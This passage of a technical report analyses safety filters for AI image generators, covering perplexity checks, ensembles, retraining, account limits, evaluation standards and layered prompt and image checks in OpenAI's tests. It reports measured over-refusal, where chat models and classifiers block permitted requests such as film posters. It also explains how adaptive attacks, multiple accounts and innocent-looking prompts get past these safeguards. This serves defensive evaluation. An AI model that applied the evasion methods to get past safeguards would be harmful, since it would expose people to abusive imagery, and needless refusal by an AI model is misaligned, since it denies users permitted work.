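A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 50 equally likely tokens. Suppose an ordinary prompt of 100 tokens has a perplexity of 50, and an attacker adds 10 scrambled tokens with a perplexity of 20,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises only to about 86, which might not stand out. The test works better if it scores short stretches of the prompt separately.

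Perplexity tests can stop an attacker who runs a standard search program without adapting it. They do little against prompts that people reword by hand, because these are ordinary language. An attacker can also make the search prefer fluent text. The main drawback of these tests is that they can wrongly flag unusual but harmless prompts, such as lists of artistic styles, rare names or words from languages that the model knows poorly. GuardT2I, a related method, made a similar error when it wrongly flagged a request containing "malayalam".

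Correcting the spelling before classification is another cheap idea, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that earlier research broke such defences easily.

### Comparing two or more models

A perturbation that fools one model may not fool another in the same way. *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence based on this, called Multi-Shield. An ordinary image classifier chooses a label, such as "parrot". CLIP then compares the picture with a short description of every possible label and chooses the best match. If the two choices differ, Multi-Shield abstains.

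The table shows results for three of the 22 classifiers tested, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. An abstention counts as a success on altered pictures, because the system has avoided a wrong answer, but as an error on unaltered ones.

| Classifier | Altered, without Multi-Shield | Altered, ordinary attack | Altered, adaptive attack | Unaltered, without and with Multi-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
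| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0% | 91.8% | 20.4% | 94.8%, 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 59.9% | 92.0% | 63.6% | 89.7%, 87.8% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 27.0% | 89.4% | 32.5% | 75.1%, 67.1% |

The ordinary attack targeted only the image classifier, and Multi-Shield caught most of the altered pictures. The adaptive attack had to make both models choose the same wrong label. Against that attack, Multi-Shield improved the adversarially trained classifiers by only 4 to 6 percentage points, while the ImageNet classifier lost 8 points on unaltered pictures. An older method that also rejects suspicious pictures did even worse, with its robust accuracy on one classifier falling from 96.1% under the ordinary attack to 0% under the adaptive one.

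Disagreement between models is less useful for a safety check that only answers "allowed" or "disallowed". Two models that are both wrong must then give the same answer, whereas on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, they can still disagree. Refusing a request whenever the models disagree is the same as refusing it whenever at least one of them flags it. Abstention adds something new only if the service has another response, such as sending the request to a slower model or a human reviewer.

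The benefit of combining several classifiers in an ensemble depends on how differently they fail, so three classifiers built on similar CLIP encoders may be little harder to fool than one. Combining different designs should help more, but mostly against transfer attacks built on a single surrogate. An attacker with the weights of every model can search for a change that fools them all, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with eight models. Training the members to differ does not solve this problem, since Tramèr and colleagues broke an ensemble trained that way.

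Each added model produces its own false alarms, so two classifiers that each flag 2% of permitted requests can together flag up to 4%.

### Reasoning and retraining

Guard models that reason before giving a verdict can connect details that look harmless separately, so they are most useful against people who hide their purpose in the wording or in a combination of inputs, as in Ye and colleagues' test of split requests.

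Reasoning offers much less protection against altered pixels, because a model that misreads a violent scene as a kitchen may then reason correctly about the wrong scene. Generating the reasoning also slows the service.

Red-teaming means paying people or running programs to find inputs that get past a check. Adding these inputs to the training data is a good way to stop people who copy a published prompt. It can also help with similar attacks. For example, Qi and colleagues' SafeGuider classifier caught scrambled prompts from programs whose output was not in its training data.

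Adversarial training generates new examples as the model changes. If the examples stay fixed instead, an attacker can search for wordings that the retrained model still misses. Tramèr and colleagues found a related problem in adversarial training itself. Some developers had combined it with their own defence and ended up with less robustness than adversarial training gives alone, because the attack they used during training was too weak to find the examples that would still fool the model.

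Retraining can also increase over-refusal if developers add only violating prompts to the training data, because the classifier may learn to flag harmless prompts that resemble them. Adding a harmless version of each new violating prompt reduces this risk, as the Latent Guard experiments showed.

### Limits on repeated attempts

A service can suspend an account after a certain number of blocked requests. Suppose it has a 95% chance of blocking each violating request, independently of the others, and suspends an account after five blocks. An attacker with one account then has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of getting a violating request through before the suspension. With ten accounts, the chance is about 92%. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the service can stop people from opening new accounts.

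The same rule can punish honest users. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of permitted requests at random, about 5% of users will be blocked at least five times in 100 permitted requests. But false alarms will be concentrated among people with particular interests, such as medical illustrators, so some groups would lose their accounts much more often. An operator could reduce this harm by counting only high-scoring violations or only blocks within a short period.

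Account limits work best against query-based attacks, especially if the service returns no scores or reasons. They do little against transfer attacks, which may need only one submission.

### How to test a defence

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence against adversarial examples were testing it with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen such defences from leading machine-learning conferences and broke all of them, usually with simpler attacks than the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

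Tramèr and colleagues set a more demanding standard for testing defences. A tester should attack the complete system, including any preprocessing, and concentrate on the components that matter most. The loss that guides the search should rise only when the attack gets closer to its goal. The tester should also try several search methods, since gradients are not always the best guide. No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, so they concluded that nobody can fully automate this kind of testing.

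In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original papers for the majority had reported attack success rates near zero.

A good test for an image generator also needs several perturbation budgets. Schlarmann and colleagues trained an encoder at a budget of 2/255, and its accuracy halved when the attack budget rose from 2/255 to 4/255. A test at 2/255 alone would have missed that drop. The test should also include kinds of attack that the developers did not use in training, such as rewording for a classifier trained on scrambled text.

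Researchers also need to report false positives at the same threshold as the attack results, because a classifier that refuses everything is impossible to fool. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's moderation service missed 91% of I2P's sexual prompts but refused only about 1% of harmless COCO captions. An open text classifier missed 25% of the sexual prompts but refused 35% of the captions. A fair comparison would require setting both classifiers to the same false positive rate.

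An attack on an image generator should count as successful only if it produces a violating image. When Qi and colleagues ran I2P's sexual prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1 without SafeGuider, only 60% produced an image that the detector NudeNet flagged.

### How published tests of prompt classifiers compare

The table applies three of these criteria to the developers' own tests of five prompt classifiers.

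| Classifier | Adaptive attack | Counted unsafe images | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | No | No | Only as part of overall accuracy |
| GuardT2I | Yes | In the adaptive test | Set to 5% in the main comparison |
| SafeGuider | Yes | In the adaptive test | 0.15% and 0.70%, on photo captions |
| HyPE | Yes | No | 1%, on photo captions |
| PromptSafe | Yes, on embeddings | Yes | 7% before the attack, 18.5% after |

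As a group, these tests are better evidence of how classifiers handle known attacks than of how they handle determined attackers. Most of the headline figures come from fixed sets of prompts written or optimised before the classifier existed. The adaptive tests are an improvement, even though each team attacked its own classifier. GuardT2I comes closest to meeting the criteria.

Some comparisons between defences also mix different measures. In their main results, Qi and colleagues report two kinds of success rate side by side, although the two are not comparable. An attack on a filter counted as a success if the prompt got past it, while an attack on a modified generator counted only if NudeNet flagged one of three pictures.

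*PromptSafe* shows that an adaptive test can give the attacker too much access and still be too weak. Besides attacking the classifier, its developers perturbed the training of the component that steers the generator away from unsafe content, and the share of unsafe images rose from 6.25% to 9.13%. No ordinary user could interfere with training. The attack also had only 20 steps and one budget, so a longer search might have produced more unsafe images.

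The evidence for defences that rewrite prompts has similar gaps. Zhang and colleagues tested DiSCO on 1,439 published prompts from earlier attacks, all aimed at producing nudity. Some of those attacks had used the weights of the generator or of its existing safeguards, but none had been optimised against DiSCO.

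## What checking before generation costs and what it adds

Input checks have several advantages, even for a service that examines every finished picture. Such a service could do without them, because an output check examines the picture itself rather than predicting it from the request. OpenAI's published tests allow an estimate of how many more violations are caught when an input check is added.

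### What an early check saves

When an input check blocks a request, the service does not have to generate the picture or examine it. Let c_F, c_G and c_H be the computing costs of the input check, the generation and the output check for one request, and let b be the share of requests that the input check blocks. The input check pays for itself if

b (c_G + c_H) > c_F

GuardT2I, a detector that reads the generator's embedding, takes 59 milliseconds to check a prompt, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes 17.8 seconds to make a picture. If cost is proportional to time, GuardT2I breaks even once it blocks about 1 request in 300, even without counting the savings from skipping the output check.

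A large guard model is less likely to save money. According to OpenAI, the faster version of Images 2.6 can make a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds. A guard model that used similar computing power for one second would have to block about one request in six to recover its cost, and the share of requests that break the rules is probably far smaller. OpenAI's system cards for 4o image generation, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't include the latency or cost of their checks.

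An operator can hide the delay by running the check while the generator works and cancelling the picture if the check flags the request. This wastes some computing power on blocked requests, but users whose requests pass don't have to wait for the check.

Late refusals also waste the user's time. In the forum thread *Moderation over-refusals on gpt-image-2 with moderation:low*, a developer describes asking for six pictures of a goth aerobics show and receiving only an error, even with the moderation setting on "low". The error listed the moderation stage as "output", so the prompt had passed the input checks and the service had apparently generated the pictures before refusing. When the error names the stage, honest users learn that the problem was the picture rather than their wording, but attackers also learn which check to work on.

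Early checks have benefits besides saving computing power. A picture that the service never makes cannot leak from its servers or upset a human reviewer. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that possessing sexual abuse images of children is a crime in most of the world, and that the children are victimised again each time somebody sees the images. Blocking such a picture after generation is better than showing it, but the service has still created it.

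For uploads, the input check also has the best chance of recognising a known illegal image, because hash matching may no longer work once the generator has redrawn the picture. The text of a request can also contain evidence that the picture lacks. For example, a user might ask for a picture of their neighbour in handcuffs and write that they want him to lose his job, but the finished picture would show only a man in handcuffs.

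### Predicting a picture that does not exist yet

The same request can produce a harmless picture on one run and a violating one on the next. Let q(x) be the probability that the generator makes a violating picture from request x. Even an ideal input check could determine only q(x), not which picture the generator will make. If q(x) is 10%, blocking the request every time prevents an average of nine harmless pictures for each violating one, while a perfect output check would block only the violating one.

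To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts specifically to produce images that violated its policy, but only 22.0% of the images in standard mode and 6.7% of those in thinking mode did. A service would presumably want to refuse many of these prompts anyway. Still, a classifier that tried to predict from the prompt alone which images would be harmful would often have been wrong.

Predicting from a prompt whether an image will be harmful is hardest when the generator adds the harmful content by itself. According to *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (The News International, 2026), the BBC reported in June 2026 that Mindgard, a British security company, had used innocent-looking instructions to make ChatGPT generate graphically violent images. No input check could have detected the injuries, because they did not exist until the generator drew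 them. OpenAI afterwards added safeguards against this type of prompt, but an operator can train a check to recognise the wording of such a request only after somebody has discovered what it produces.

### How much each layer caught in Images 2.0

The system card for Images 2.0, from April 2026, shows how much a prompt check adds to an image check. OpenAI generated 3,112 images in standard mode. A grader model judged each image ten times, and the consensus was that 685 violated the policy. OpenAI then measured separately whether its prompt layer would have caught the request and whether its image layer would have caught the picture. In thinking mode the prompts produced few violating images, so OpenAI ran them again until it had 6,944 images, 464 of which violated the policy.

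| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Caught only by the prompt layer | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught only by the image layer | 129 (18.8%) | 184 (39.7%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

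An operator who can run only one of these layers should choose the image layer. But the 8.8 percentage points that the prompt layer added in standard mode understate its usefulness. The image layer alone would have missed 87 violating images, and adding the prompt layer cut that number by 69%, to 27. In thinking mode, it cut the number by 46%, from 107 to 58.

If the prompt layer had missed every image that the image layer missed, it would have added nothing, and all 87 would have escaped. If the two layers had erred independently, the expected number of escapes would have been the number of violating images multiplied by both miss rates:

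685 × (156/685) × (87/685) ≈ 20 in standard mode

464 × (242/464) × (107/464) ≈ 56 in thinking mode

The actual numbers were 27 and 58. The difference in thinking mode could easily be due to chance, and the difference in standard mode is borderline. So on these prompts, the two layers' errors were nearly independent. Pictures that were hard for the image layer to recognise were only slightly more likely than others to come from prompts that the prompt layer missed. This is plausible because one layer classifies words and the other pixels.

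Both layers had lower recall in thinking mode, but this doesn't mean that thinking mode was less safe, because violating images that escaped both layers made up almost the same share of all generated images in each mode (0.87% in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode). In thinking mode, the model probably turns the most obvious disallowed requests into harmless pictures, which leaves the harder cases for the checks. Recall can therefore fall when a developer makes the generator safer.

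The recall figures may also be too high. The grader is a model, and if it misses the same kinds of violation as OpenAI's safety models, those images are left out of the count of 685. OpenAI does not report how often people agreed with the grader. The White Circle team tested other image judges and found large disagreements with human reviewers, although those judges were older and simpler.

A more serious limit is that OpenAI wrote the prompts to elicit violations but does not report that anyone optimised them against its classifiers. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transstratal Adversarial Attack*, targeted several layers of defence at once and achieved an average success rate of 85.6% across 14 image generators and 17 safety modules. Multiplying the layers' miss rates is a poor way to estimate how often such an attack succeeds, because the attacker searches for requests that every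 layer misses.

### Results by type of harm in Images 2.5

In September 2026, OpenAI published a similar test of two versions of Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 as a baseline. Each prompt led to a safe picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that would have reached the user. The table gives the overall results and the results for three of the nine categories.

| Prompts | Generator | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
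|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| All | Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| All | Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | Images 2.5 Sunburst | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | Images 2.5 Sunburst | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The unsafe rates for Images 2.5 are lower than the baseline, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The figures are also not comparable with those from April, when fewer than 0.9% of the Images 2.0 results were unsafe in either mode, because the test and possibly the safeguards had since changed.

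The service relies on blocking far more for sexual content than for the other categories. Most prompts for hateful images led to a safe picture, so a failure of the checks would often have done no harm. Sexual prompts led to a safe picture only about a tenth of the time, and the service blocked nearly all the rest. The generator might have drawn most of what these prompts asked for, or the early checks might have stopped requests that would have produced harmless pictures. The results do not separate blocks before generation from blocks after it, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

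The checks seem weakest on prompts about wrongdoing. Excluding prompts that led to a safe picture, about 22% of the prompts about wrongdoing produced an unsafe picture instead of being blocked, compared with 0.6% of the sexual prompts. A classifier can often recognise nudity from shapes and colours, but it needs knowledge of the subject to judge whether a diagram would help somebody commit a crime.

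Some categories are small. The percentages are consistent with 193 prompts for sexual content, where 0.52% would be a single picture, and 39 for extremism, where both versions of Images 2.5 had an unsafe rate of 0%. With 39 prompts, a true unsafe rate of 7% would still produce no unsafe pictures about one time in twenty.

### Over-refusal

OpenAI measured over-refusal for 4o image generation in March 2025, with and without refusals by the chat model. The prompt and output checks were on in both cases.

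| Test requests | Chat model can refuse | Not unsafe | Not over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| From human testers | No | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| From human testers | Yes | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Generated automatically | No | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| Generated automatically | Yes | 97.5% | 83.0% |
| Based on real-world scenarios | No | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| Based on real-world scenarios | Yes | 93.2% | 99.3% |

On the human testers' requests, the chat model's refusals cut the unsafe share from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusal from 5.9% to 14.4%. Over-refusal rose by more than five percentage points for each point the unsafe share fell.

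Violent, abusive and hateful imagery accounted for much of this. In the 1,266 human-written examples of such imagery, the unsafe share fell from 8.6% to 4.8%, while over-refusal rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic content, over-refusal rose only from 8.8% to 11.6%. OpenAI's policy generally allowed violence in art and fiction, and a chat model that refuses every request mentioning blood will refuse many requests for film posters and history lessons. OpenAI says it is challenging to set the boundary between harmful gore and violence with a creative, educational or documentary purpose.

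On requests based on real-world scenarios, the chat model's refusals made almost no difference to either measure. Human testers deliberately write requests near the boundary of the policy, where mistakes are common, and ordinary users mostly don't. The high over-refusal rates on the testers' requests are therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary users are wrongly refused, though people whose work regularly involves such requests may also see high rates.

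The unsafe share was higher on the realistic requests, at about 7%, than on requests testers had written to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the realistic set may have contained a different mix of subjects.

The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain no figure for over-refusal, the blocking of permitted requests. Images 2.5 blocked slightly fewer of the adversarial prompts than Images 2.0 did, but that doesn't show whether it also blocked fewer permitted requests. Outside tests provide only part of the missing evidence. In EditSafetyBench, for example, two commercial editors blocked about one in five requests to make an unsafe picture milder.

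This omission matters because OpenAI has said it wants to refuse less. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written the week 4o image generation launched, the company's head of model behaviour described a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. Without figures for permitted requests, outsiders can't tell how far later versions have made that shift.

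### False alarms in a million requests

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 0.1% violate its policy. Its input check has a recall of 62.3% and a false positive rate of 5.2%, the rates Meta measured for Llama Guard 3 Vision on chat prompts.

The check catches 623 of the 1,000 violating requests, but it also flags about 52,000 of the 999,000 permitted ones. Only about 1.2% of the flagged requests are violations. If the service blocks every flagged request, nearly all the computing power it saves comes from not making pictures that it should have made.

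When violations are rare, precision depends mainly on the false positive rate. At the current recall, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.06%, more than 80 times lower, to make half of the flags correct. Raising recall to 100% at the current false positive rate would make only about 1.9% of them correct.

### Thresholds and second checks

Whether a 1.2% chance of a violation justifies a refusal depends on how bad the violation would be. Let p be the probability that a request is violating, C_miss the harm of letting through a violating request and C_refuse the harm of refusing a permitted one. Refusal causes less expected harm if

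p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_refuse

which is the same as

p > C_refuse / (C_refuse + C_miss)

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the service should refuse when p is above about 9%; if it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. In the example with a million requests, blocking every flagged request makes sense only if a miss is more than 83 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Most people would accept that ratio for sexual images of children, but few would for a film poster with slightly too much blood. A single threshold for all kinds of harm will therefore be too lenient for some and too strict for others.

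Setting thresholds this way requires a separate score for each kind of harm, and each score must match the actual probability of a violation. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that 80% of requests with that score are violations. Operators have to check this on their own traffic, because the probability depends on how common violations are there.

A good output check allows a more lenient input check. In the standard-mode test of Images 2.0, the output check caught 129 of the 156 violating images that the input check missed, or about 83%. If a miss at the input would be 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal without an output check, catching 83% of misses reduces the average to about 17 times as bad. The input check can then refuse prompts only when the probability of a violation exceeds about 5.5%, rather than about 1%, which spares many permitted requests. This reasoning does not apply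 to images whose mere creation is harmful.

A service can also send flagged requests to a slower, more accurate check instead of refusing them immediately. In the example above, this check would have to examine only about 5.3% of the traffic. If it confirmed 90% of the violating requests it received and wrongly confirmed 5% of the permitted ones, it would block 561 violating requests and about 2,600 permitted ones. Wrong refusals would fall by 95%, but the service would miss 62 more violations. These rates are invented, and a real second check might do worse because the permitted requests that the first check wrongly flags are probably harder to classify than average.

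If the service blocks a request only when both checks flag it, someone who wants a forbidden picture needs to fool only one of them, while attacks that cause false alarms become harder. An operator could limit this weakness by blocking immediately when the first score is very high and running the second check only when the score is in the middle range. The service can also rewrite a doubtful request or apply a stricter threshold to the finished picture instead of refusing.

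Better classifiers can reduce false alarms without extra stages. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new classifier for child sexual abuse images would flag 48% fewer uploads for review than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive images. Each flagged image would be about twice as likely to contain abuse.

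Tests by outside companies measured different things, so their figures do not give a single accuracy rate. Human reviewers at fal confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse images, which is a measure of precision. SafetyKit measured recall and reported that the classifier detected 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that share also depends on the company's own rules, so it is a less direct measure of precision or recall.

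### Who bears the errors

False alarms and misses usually harm different people. A user who is wrongly refused loses time, a picture or sometimes an account, but knows about the refusal and can complain, as the developers on OpenAI's forum did. When a check misses a fake sexual image or a smear, the victim is often someone who has never used the service and may not know the picture exists. An operator who adjusts thresholds in response to complaints will therefore hear much more about false alarms than about misses.

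A classifier can also have a higher miss rate for some groups than for others. In OpenAI's test, its abuse-image classifier missed a much larger share of the images tagged as Black than of the others. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that if the test set resembles real material, the abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. A lower threshold would catch more of these images but might leave much of the gap.

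The better remedy is to find out why the classifier performs worse on these images and to improve its training data. OpenAI does not fully control this because it depends on datasets from third parties. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database, to have different error rates. They also point out that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so there may be further differences within the published groups.

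The harm from a false alarm depends on how the operator responds to it. OpenAI is adding warnings to ChatGPT that interrupt attempts to find abuse material and point people towards help. According to Newsroom America, the company will also remove the flagged conversation and pause the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. A wrongly flagged user can recover fairly easily from a one-day pause, but a mistaken report to the police could do lasting damage. An operator therefore needs much stronger evidence for a report than for a warning, and ideally a human should review the case first.

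### When users control the generator

These thresholds matter only while an operator controls the computer that runs the checks. Anyone who downloads an open-weight image generator can run it without its input and output filters.

A developer who plans to release a generator's weights can try to make the generator itself less able to produce harmful pictures, for example by leaving sexual images out of its training data. This protection is harder to remove than a separate filter, but users may be able to restore the ability by training the model on their own pictures.
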